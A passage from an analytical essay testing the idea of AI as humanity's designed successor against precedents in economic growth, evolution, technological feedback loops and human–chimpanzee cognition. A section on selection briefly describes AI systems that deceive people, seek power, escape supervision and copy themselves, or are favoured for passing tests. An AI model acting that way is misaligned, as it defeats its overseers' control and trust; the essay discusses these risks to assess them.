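Roodman's test of his own model is more informative. He fitted it to the data up to a certain date, simulated the years up to the next data point, and checked where the real figure fell among the simulations. The figure for 1820 was higher than about 95 per cent of them. Those for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had been fitted to the earlier growth each time. So the nineteenth century looks like a change of pace, as Hanson would expect, and not just a lucky stretch on a smooth curve. But all four figures since 1990 were unusually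 low. The essay *1960*, whose subtitle calls it the year the singularity was cancelled, makes a similar point. Doubling times had been falling along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but then they stopped following it.

The recent slowdown fits neither theory well, because Hanson's curve also implies that growth should still be speeding up. But neither theory rules out a slow period. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he says nobody can be sure this one will.

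It may not matter much which curve is right. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay about whether this could be the most important century in history, both allow for an enormous acceleration before 2100. The essay concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess if they do.

### Kurzweil's milestones

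The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends the idea of acceleration to the whole history of life. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, mainly credits him and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with popularizing the singularity. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the results of each stage to produce the next, so each stage arrives faster. Machine intelligence would then continue a very old trend. He supports this with a log-log chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps between milestones shrink along a nearly straight line.

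Critics object that he selected the milestones, and selection alone can produce the line. If someone picks one event from a billion years ago, another from 100 million years ago, another from 10 million, and so on, the gaps are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million. These fall on a perfect line whatever the events were. A scholar in 1500 who picked events the same way would have drawn the same line, leading up to 1500.

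The growth curves don't have this problem, because they use other people's estimates of output, even if those estimates are poor. So Kurzweil's general idea may be right, but his chart adds little evidence for it.

### Units that join into larger ones

Biology offers a different sort of precedent, in which the living units themselves change. In 1995 the theoretical biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions" in evolution, from molecules that came together inside compartments, through complex cells, sex and many-celled bodies, to insect colonies and human language. In these transitions, things that could once reproduce alone join into something that reproduces only as a whole, the parts specialise, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear, which gives selection something new to act on. The human body is a clear example. Its cells descend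 from cells that lived alone, but most of them now do one job and die with the body.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research team at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that AI is another evolutionary transition, a change he calls "both new and familiar". In the chapter *Evolutionary Transition* he adds several recent cases to the list, including farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution, which he calls a symbiosis between people and heat engines. He thinks AI belongs there because until the 2020s all complex thinking took place in people's brains, and now many machines will do it too.

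His best evidence is how much people now depend on one another and on technology. City dwellers can no more survive alone than a cell can outside the body. He says a weapon that destroyed all electronics would not have been a catastrophe in the United States of 1924, but a century later it would quickly cause mass death.

AI fits this pattern only in part. It clearly involves specialisation and new ways of storing information, but computers never reproduced on their own, and people can still have children without them. Agüera y Arcas's example also concerns electronics in general, and society could presumably carry on if it lost its AI systems tomorrow, though with some disruption. People may come to depend on AI as completely as they now depend on electricity, which would strengthen his case.

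If Agüera y Arcas is right, the word "successor" becomes harder to apply. He notes that complex cells did not replace bacteria, and social insects did not replace solitary ones. Humans might likewise continue as part of something larger. But the cells in a body survive without controlling where it goes. Humans in that position would no longer be the main force shaping the future, even if nothing had displaced them.

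He also thinks that major transitions are coming faster, because better learners can more easily produce still better learners. This is plausible, but he gives no rate, so we can't tell from his argument whether the next transition will take ten years or five hundred.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, use the same history to argue about what form machine intelligence will take. They say past intelligence explosions came from new social groupings and never from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law produced institutions that held more knowledge than their members did. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system still worked. Evans and colleagues conclude that the next explosion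 will come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and that the idea of a single machine improving itself is "almost certainly wrong".

Evans and colleagues take their AI evidence from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They report that this reasoning resembles a debate between several viewpoints, and that the models become more accurate when researchers amplify the debate. Models rewarded only for correct answers also became more conversational.

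These results are interesting, but they don't support such a confident conclusion. A machine that reasons by internal debate could still be the single self-improving machine that Good described, just as a person who argues with herself is still one person. The history is also less one-sided than the argument implies. The brains of human ancestors grew a great deal, and Hanson treats brain growth as the mode that came before the human economy. The argument does show that an intelligence explosion need not involve a single machine, and that anyone who uses the past as a guide should probably expect institutions to matter.

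### What the tipping-point argument can keep

People who argue from precedent accept much of the tipping-point argument, including that the pace of change can rise enormously and that the trend within one period is a bad guide to the next. Someone in 1600 who extended the farming era's 909-year doubling time would have expected output to grow by a little over a third by 2000, but it grew 37-fold in the twentieth century alone.

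Economic history poses a problem for the view that a trend lasts as long as the process behind it. Growth sped up enormously between the farming and industrial eras, although the human brain, which does the searching in Yudkowsky's account, hardly changed. He can reply that science improved the search. But then such changes have happened before, and there is some record of what happened to growth when they did.

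Hanson expects a great speed-up even if machines don't design better machines and merely become as good as people at most mental tasks. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and factories could turn out such machines far faster than parents can raise and educate children. Falling computer prices would then make labor cheaper every year. This would be a change of mechanism and pace without an intelligence explosion, although whether such machines would count as successors depends on how much control people kept.

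Defenders of the tipping-point argument can answer that humans ran the economy through both of Hanson's transitions. The closest parallel in his data to a successor taking over from humans is the step from animal brains to the human economy, where the measurements are least comparable. His speed-ups may therefore be evidence of how fast a human economy can change, but much weaker evidence of what happens when humans stop running it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether extrapolating from economic eras can tell anyone what to expect, as part of a wider dispute over which past cases are relevant to AI.

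A weaker claim, which Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* calls an "ignorance perspective", is harder to reject. Someone who trusts none of the detailed models still knows that growth has sped up significantly over history, and should therefore give some probability to the possibility that it will speed up again. This argument provides no date or doubling time, but it does use the past as evidence, and it counts against confidence that growth will continue at its present rate.

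## The case that humans are doing nothing new in kind

Defenders of the continuity view mostly dispute the second step of the tipping-point argument, the claim that humans are the first species to deliberately design a successor. They doubt that humans are doing anything importantly new, and some doubt that "designing" and "successor" are the right words.

### Tools that build better tools

A smith can use a hammer to make a better hammer. Hanson described the general pattern in a 2008 post that opens his collected debate with Yudkowsky. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and a chain of such aids can lead back to the tool it started from. In 2010, the software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam used such loops to argue that self-improving machines would be less novel than people expect.

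Naam's main example, which Vinding quotes at length, is the chip maker Intel. Intel uses large teams of people and computers to design its microprocessors. Faster chips make its design computers more powerful, so they can run more sophisticated simulations, and the design software can take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each chip. Each new chip therefore helps Intel produce the next one. Naam calls such companies self-improving superintelligences, because people who work together with software and online libraries can do things that no unaided person can.

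This loop has not produced runaway growth. Naam observed that Google's revenue, staff and server count were growing more slowly, in percentage terms, than before, and that the same was true of Intel and most other large technology companies. He thinks negative feedback usually catches up with positive feedback. In a later debate, Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he called corporations "semi-autonomous super-human intelligences" and noted that they don't seem to have had a fast takeoff.

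Revenue is an odd measure, though, because a company's sales growth slows once it has sold to most of its possible customers, whatever its engineers are achieving. The quantity that fed back into Intel's work was computing power, which for decades doubled every 18 months or so. A reader commenting on SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) made a similar point, writing that the combined intelligence of Intel's people and processors was growing exponentially. Steady doubling is still not an explosion, in which the doubling time would keep shrinking. So Naam was right that Intel's feedback loop did not explode, but the slowing sales growth of large firms is poor evidence about why.

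He offered a better reason in two posts from 2014, which the essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes and criticises. Suppose that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, and that the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. The AI can manage a task twice as hard as its builders could, so its successor has an intelligence of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next two reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4. (Naam also wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That looks like a slip, since it would make the AI worse at the job than the team that built it.)

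Gwern objects that Naam holds resources fixed, even though a capable AI could get many more computers. The ceiling is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI that stopped at 4 would be four times as intelligent as the entire team that built the first one.

A company also differs from a machine in that nobody can copy it. William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, shares Naam's doubts about a sudden takeoff and adds that testing improvements could slow an AI down. If it tests 1,000 possible improvements, and each test takes 12 hours and needs all of its computers, one round lasts 1.4 years. But Hertling points out that once a chess program beats the best players, millions of computers can run it, and he expects the same of more general AI. If computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, a system that needs 10,000 computers will need about 100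 after ten years and one after twenty.

People also pool their intelligence rather badly. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky mentions a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated on an online forum led by four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and Kasparov could not have built a microprocessor by himself. Firms clearly know more than any person and can do more things at once, but it's less clear that they think better than their best people about any one problem.

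### From the firm to the whole economy

Intel depends on suppliers, power stations, universities and customers. Vinding therefore extends Naam's argument from the company to the world economy, to which even the largest firms contribute only modestly. He points out that computer programs already produce drawings and calculations that engineers need and no human could make. Vinding doubts that human programmers are the main obstacle to better machines. Even if they were, and a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, he thinks chip production and energy would soon limit progress. In his view, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

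In his reply to Gloor and Tobias Baumann on intelligence, he also writes that "it's tools all the way down": RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which went on to build brains. If so, tools were improving tools billions of years before humans existed. But RNA did not intend anything, so a sense of "tool" broad enough to include it no longer bears on the claim about deliberate design.

The extension to the economy is more useful because it identifies what else would have to grow if machine intelligence grew, and explains why a large gain in one kind of work may have little effect overall. But it doesn't establish that growth will stay steady. Vinding's doubts about another great speed-up rest on recent trends in economic and hardware growth, and someone who expects AI to break those trends has no reason to share the doubts.

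François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that most systems are already recursively self-improving. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire can raise a larger army, and a richer investor has more to invest. According to Chollet, such systems improve at a roughly steady rate or level off instead of exploding, because some other part becomes a bottleneck or an opposing force appears. He thought the self-improving system was civilisation as a whole, and that AI would be one more contributor to it.

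Yudkowsky replied that world economic output plainly refutes the claim of linear progress. Chollet's example of the investor also counts against him, since money at a fixed rate of interest grows exponentially. His claim is stronger for science, where Yudkowsky broadly agrees that progress has recently been linear. They disagree about the cause. Yudkowsky tends to blame human bureaucracies, and would not expect a single machine to have the same trouble.

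Chollet's explanation is that discoveries get harder to make. To illustrate this in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 units of effort, and take the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can make with that effort. On average the first collects 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interprets this as an exponential decline and applies it to an AI that researches AI. If each discovery is worth, say, half as much as the one before, all of them together are worth less than twice the first, and the AI soon stops getting better at research.

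Chollet's figures don't look exponential. An exponential decline needs a constant ratio, but the second researcher gets 39 per cent of the first one's total and the third gets 79 per cent of the second's. More seriously, the discoveries run out because he put a finite number of them into the model, and he says he had no data. He also allows that an AI could improve exponentially for a while if enough big discoveries remained. His model doesn't show whether that period would end just above human ability or far beyond it.

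### What happens when people leave the loop

Some of the disagreement about whether the loop is new is about definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work of improving AI to AI doing all of it. By a definition that broad, the loop is already running.

But every loop that Naam, Vinding and Chollet cite from human history depended on human brains, which hardly changed while the tools improved. This is the best reply to all three, because a part that doesn't improve can slow the whole loop even when the other parts improve very fast.

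Suppose a chip takes 100 weeks to design, 50 of human thought and 50 of computation, and each new chip doubles the speed of computation. The next design takes 75 weeks, then 62.5, then about 56, and no design ever takes less than 50. If machines also do the thinking, and it speeds up at the same rate, the design times become 100 weeks, 50, 25 and so on, and any number of generations would fit into 200 weeks. Someone who had only seen the process with people in it would reasonably have concluded that design times always level off.

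No real process would fit endless generations into four years, because of the other bottlenecks Vinding describes. If 10 of the original 100 weeks were factory work that nothing could speed up, the time per generation would fall towards 10 weeks instead of zero. There would be no explosion, but chips would eventually arrive ten times as fast as at the start. So the pace can still increase a lot despite a bottleneck, and the size of the increase depends on how much of the work can't be sped up.

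Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." Yudkowsky called this startling. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new physical experiments. He guessed that their progress might be 50 times as fast, and that computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. Even if both guesses are wrong, it's hard to believe that researchers who could do three years of thinking in a day would make no difference to the pace.

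Yudkowsky's other evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed the knowledge that generations of players had built up through books, recorded games and teaching. This is a real case of a learning loop with no people inside it, but it is an unusually easy one, because the rules of Go settle who has won and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. DeepMind's engineers also wrote the learning method, which stayed the same throughout, so the program got better at Go but not at designing programs.

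Yudkowsky calls the mistake he thinks Chollet makes "precedented, therefore harmless". A nuclear chain reaction and a savings account are both positive feedback loops, but neutrons multiply much faster than money. An old type of loop can therefore behave quite differently when its parts are faster. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers the pace of a new loop from the existence of old ones, but it doesn't show that a loop of machines would be fast.

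Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* reported in May 2026 that humans were still involved in the work, although the evaluation group METR guesses that AI is behind perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam accepted that AI is helping to improve itself, but argued that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is a better argument than Naam's earlier one about Intel, because it addresses AI improving itself, which is what people are worried about.

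### Training, breeding and design

An engineer who designs a bridge decides what every part is for. A large language model consists of billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training to lower an error score.

A model with only one number, *w*, is enough to show how this works. Suppose the model multiplies its input by *w*, that *w* starts at 1, and that the right output for an input of 2 is 6. The model produces 2, which is 4 too low. If the score is the square of the error, it stands at 16. The computer then works out the slope, meaning how fast the score changes as *w* rises, and applies the rule

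new *w* = *w* − *r* × slope

where *r* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Here the slope is −16. With *r* at 0.05, *w* rises from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the score falls to about 5.8. After more steps *w* settles close to 3, although nobody typed in a 3.

In a language model, the score mostly measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text, and later rounds of training reward answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. Nobody decides what any particular number in the model is for, so researchers who want to know how the model does something have to study it after training, much as biologists study an animal.

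If AI companies are really breeding their systems, animal breeding is an obvious precedent. Since before they could write, people have chosen which animals mate without knowing what any gene does, and have sometimes got traits they didn't want. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Likewise, training a model to give answers that people approve of can produce a model that flatters them.

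But comparing training to breeding makes training look more haphazard than it is. Breeders have to wait for useful variants to turn up by chance, while in training the computer calculates which way to change each of the model's billions of numbers and adjusts them together. Breeders of dogs and wheat also weren't trying to produce something that could take over the breeding.

Engineers keep some foresight, mainly in deciding which data to use, what to reward and how large to make the model, and they can test the result before release. They can often use small trial models to predict a large model's error quite well, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities it will have. "Deliberately" therefore describes what AI companies aim for, but is a poor description of how the details come about. An accurate version of the premise would say that humans are the first species to breed a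 possible successor on purpose, by a method much faster than ordinary breeding. This weaker claim leaves more room for selection to keep operating.

### Whether selection stops

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will continue among AI systems. Natural selection needs variation, traits that carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop the less successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AI systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wants this.

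Naam, who is much less worried about AI, gave a good example of such pressure in his debate with Dvorsky. Humans piloted drones by radio, but enemies can jam radio signals and human reflexes are slow. A country that lets its drones act alone will eventually have an edge on the battlefield, so autonomy is, in his words, "evolutionarily selected for."

If Hendrycks is right, the tipping-point argument is too sweeping. The theory of natural selection could help predict which kinds of machine will spread, even if evolution's timescale is no guide to the future.

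The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is much closer to domestication than to natural selection. They accept that it meets the minimal definition of selection, but people with foresight do the selecting and can favor obedience and docility, as farmers have done with cattle. The more that intelligent planners steer the process, the less reason there is to expect AI systems to develop the selfishness of wild animals. They agree that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral", meaning that they escaped supervision and began to copy themselves and compete.

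Their distinction is sound, and Hendrycks moves too quickly from competition to selfishness. Customers rarely pay for software that disobeys them. But domestication gives breeders what they want, which is not always docility. People have bred dogs to fight. In Naam's example, generals select drones for their ability to act without human control. Also, a company can select only for what it can observe. A farmer soon notices a bull that charges, whereas a company mainly knows how its model behaved in tests, so it may favour models that are good at passing tests.

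Domestication also depends on the farmer, rather than the cattle, choosing which calves to keep. If AI systems came to choose the data, the rewards and the versions to keep for the next generation, the comparison with domestication would no longer give any reason to expect them to be docile towards people.

### Successor or normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to treating AI as a successor or as something like a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but remained things that people use. They argue that after someone invents a method, other people have to build useful products with it and organisations have to rearrange their work around those products, which often takes decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric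 motors until their owners changed the layout of the buildings and how people worked in them.

Like Vinding, they think people tend to confuse intelligence with power, and they credit humanity's growing control over the world to knowledge and technology rather than better brains. This suggests AI could keep adding to what humans can do without replacing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Later in 2025, they wrote a joint piece with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who expect very rapid change. Both groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds a much stronger kind of general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not claim that every possible machine would be a tool.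 They disagree with the tipping-point view largely about whether and when this stronger AI will exist.

The argument about slow adoption is strong for tools that people have to learn to use, but weaker for a system that could do a whole job unaided, because much of the delay comes from retraining people and reorganising their work. The argument is probably weakest for AI companies, which have strong reasons to adopt their own products quickly. Hospitals and courts may well take decades to adopt AI, but that need not delay the use of AI to improve AI.

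Steady growth also wouldn't rule out a successor to humans. Vinding finds it extremely difficult to imagine other agents taking control of the world's technology, since so many people run it together. But control could pass gradually. The world economy could keep growing at 3 per cent a year while firms, and then ministries, handed their decisions one by one to machines that decided better or more cheaply. Each step would look like an ordinary software purchase, but by the end humans would no longer be the main force shaping the future.

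## What separated humans from chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about 7 million years ago, but humans now dominate the planet, and wild chimpanzees survive largely where humans let them. This contrast seems to support the premise missing from the tipping-point argument, that a large gain in cognitive ability brings a large gain in the ability to achieve goals.

Whether the comparison with chimpanzees supports the argument depends on where human power came from. Individual brains may have become so much better at thinking that they made humans powerful. The power may instead have come from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that each generation learns from the last and improves. Or brains may have improved just enough to sustain cumulative culture, which then produced the rest of the power.

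If humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly because of better brains, a better brain might transform the world on its own. If the main cause was culture, the rise of humans took a great many minds and a very long time, and one brilliant newcomer would achieve much less. If there was a threshold, most improvements to a brain would change little, but the one that crossed it would change nearly everything.

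The smartest animal in an area doesn't usually dominate it. In the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a self-described non-expert observes that chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which sometimes kill them, and knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal controls its surroundings. Human dominance therefore needs a more specific explanation than humans being the most intelligent species.

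### A large primate brain

Textbooks used to put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls asking senior researchers where the figure came from, and none could name a source. In *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, she told Luke Muehlhauser (2014) that her laboratory turns brain tissue into a soup of known volume, stains the DNA, and counts the cell nuclei under a microscope. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so this count gives the number of cells.

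Her counts show that brains of the same size can hold very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, because larger rodent brains also have larger neurons. In primates, the power is about 1.06. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes a rodent brain 35 times heavier but a primate brain only 11 times heavier. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

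By the rule relating brain size to neuron count in primates, a brain of 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group counted 86 billion in humans, and she concluded that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up. On her view, humans think better than other primates largely because they have more neurons.

The total number of neurons can't be all that matters, though. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement and may be so large because of the trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain where much of thinking happens, has only about a third as many neurons as the human one. Herculano-Houzel therefore told Muehlhauser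 that the number of neurons in the cortex is probably what limits cognitive ability.

But the human cortex fits her primate rule rather badly. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons there, and the count was 16 billion. Humans also may not have the most cortical neurons. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for whales and elephants, but *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimates some 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale. Pilot whales have no hands and can't light fires under water, so their lack of technology doesn't prove that they think badly, but it does suggest that having many cortical neurons isn't sufficient for power.

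The human figure is also less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, a sample consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and found between 62 and 72 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel predicts 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee (she has not counted them), so even the lowest human count is more than twice as high.

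Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, and may even be subject to a "thresholding effect." She notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Yet gorillas have not built anything that baboons couldn't. Her suggestion is speculative, since she has no measure of ability to compare with her neuron counts, but some such effect seems necessary if the number of neurons is to explain why the difference between gorillas and humans matters so much more than the one between baboons and gorillas.

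Neurons are also expensive. In Herculano-Houzel's chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she puts the cost at 6 kilocalories a day for every billion, or about 516 for a human brain. The 60 billion neurons that humans have added since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain cost 360 kilocalories a day, which she thinks apes could hardly find on a raw diet. Cooking makes food quicker to eat and gives more energy, so she credits fire with a near doubling of neurons between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. (Her own estimates for the two, 62 and 86 billion, make it an increase of about 40 per cent.)

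If she is right about cooking, a simple kind of culture came before the large human brain. People learn from others how to keep a fire and prepare food, so this culture would have helped supply the energy for the brain that later made better culture possible.

### How fast the brain grew

The earliest members of the human line had brains of around 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and the average peaked at about 1,500 in the late Palaeolithic, before farming. That is a little over two doublings in seven million years, or one every 3.3 million years. By Hanson's figure, the largest animal brains doubled once in 34 million years, so brains in the human line grew about ten times as fast. That was still extremely slow compared with anything people have done since.

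Researchers disagree about whether the human brain grew steadily. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) assembled 285 fossil skulls from the human line. They compared each skull with the average for its own species, and separately compared the species with one another, allowing for body size and how closely the species were related. Within species, later skulls were larger than earlier ones, and the trend was steeper in more recent species. They found no separate trend over time between species. So the brain apparently grew gradually within each population, rather than mainly in jumps when new species appeared.

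Püschel and colleagues think this pattern fits a feedback loop, in which larger brains supported more culture, technology or language, and these in turn favoured larger brains. It does fit, but many other causes could also make growth accelerate. Also, 184 of the skulls had no body size estimate, so the researchers drew one at random from the range for the species. They repeated the analysis a thousand times with different draws and different family trees, which is a sensible way to handle missing data but doesn't supply the missing measurements.

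An earlier analysis, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also favoured acceleration. By contrast, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* emphasises long periods without brain growth. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen studies and found growth from 2 to 1.5 million years ago, little change until 700,000 years ago, and then growth again. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a step increase of 80 per cent in brain size with the arrival of *Homo erectus*, about 1.9 million years ago.

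Part of this disagreement is about time resolution. Gingerich sorted the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, each containing about 4,000 human generations. A change that looks sudden at that scale could have happened gradually over thousands of generations. None of these studies provides evidence of a jump within a few lifetimes.

Brain size can't explain the great speed-ups in economic growth, because they came after human brains had peaked in size. Brains have shrunk somewhat since the late Palaeolithic.

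Species with small brains could also do more than one might expect. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of roughly 400 millilitres, about the size of a chimpanzee's. Archaeologists found its bones among stone tools.

### Toddlers and chimpanzees

Brain measurements are a poor substitute for testing what the animals can do. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They reasoned that if humans have more general intelligence, the children should outperform the apes on every task. If humans are specialised for learning from others, children this young should be ahead mainly on social tasks, because they haven't yet had much time to use what they learn.

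The battery had 16 tasks and took each participant three to five hours. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. For example, participants had to track a reward after the experimenter moved its container, pick the larger of two amounts, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a demonstrated solution, understand hints about where a reward was, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

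| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | 74% | 33 to 36% | 33 to 36% |

Chimpanzees and children scored equally on the physical tasks overall, but differed on individual ones. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities, using the stick, and tracking rewards that changed places, while children were better at judging causes before they acted. Children also did better on five of the six social tasks.

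Herrmann and colleagues take this as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. In their view, children start with special skills for learning from other people and later use these to develop most of the other abilities that distinguish adult humans. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A toddler who already matches them at physical reasoning will be far ahead by the age of ten, and the test doesn't show whether this will be due to her culture or to her brain, which still has most of its development to come. Every experimenter was also human, which surely made the social tasks easier for the children. The apes had grown up in close contact with human keepers, so they had some familiarity with human gestures, but reading another species is still harder than reading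 one's own. The results are therefore good evidence that the social advantage appears early, but weaker evidence that humans have no general advantage.

Chimpanzees once seemed to have better working memory for numerals than humans. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who saw five numerals scattered over a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. He then had to touch the squares in numerical order, which he did correctly about 79 per cent of the time, and none of the nine humans tested came close to that score.

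But Ayumu had practised, unlike the humans. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. In 2010, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students did substantially better than Ayumu after practising. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, quotes Cook and Wilson's complaint that the popular and scientific media had repeated the original claim uncritically, and admits that he had repeated it himself.

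The comparison of one chimpanzee with four practised humans removes the best-known example of a chimpanzee beating people at a mental task, though it is too small to settle which species has the better memory. The example was tempting for the culture side of the argument because it suggested that the human brain was nothing special. The episode also shows how easily a difference in practice can be mistaken for a difference between species in any comparison of this kind.

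### Culture that accumulates

Many animals learn from one another, but traditions that keep improving are much rarer and perhaps unique to humans. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tried to produce one in the laboratory with a puzzle box that opened in three stages. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial then released the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the apes and monkeys, and stickers of increasing size for the children.

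| | Time with the box | Reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 4 | 2.5 hours | 15 of 35 |
| Chimpanzees | 30 hours | 1 of 33 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | none |

In another experiment, Dean and colleagues trained a few female chimpanzees to do all three stages in front of their groups, but this made little difference.

The children treated the box as a joint activity. They gave one another instructions 23 times ("push that button there"), copied what they had just seen, and 215 times gave another child a sticker they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away food. Every child who reached the final stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others, while seven of the eight children who solved nothing had no such support. Dean and colleagues also tested other explanations for the animals' failure, including theft by group members and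 dominant animals monopolizing the box, and found little evidence for them.

They conclude that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity. This is plausible, but the evidence within the groups of children is only correlational. A sociable child may get more help but do well because they also spend more time near the box. As with Ayumu, prior practice may explain part of the difference between the species, since three-year-olds in Scotland grow up pressing buttons.

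Two experiments from 2024 narrowed the gap between humans and other animals. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all. None of them worked out how to open it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open it. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues used a box that required a bee to make an unrewarded move before the one that exposed the sugar. No bee solved it unaided, but about a third of those that could watch a trained bee did.

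So other animals can learn things from one another they don't invent for themselves, an ability many researchers had regarded as the core of cumulative culture. But in both experiments people supplied the invention, and the animals didn't improve on it. Human culture differs in that learners add to what they are taught, and the people they teach add more.

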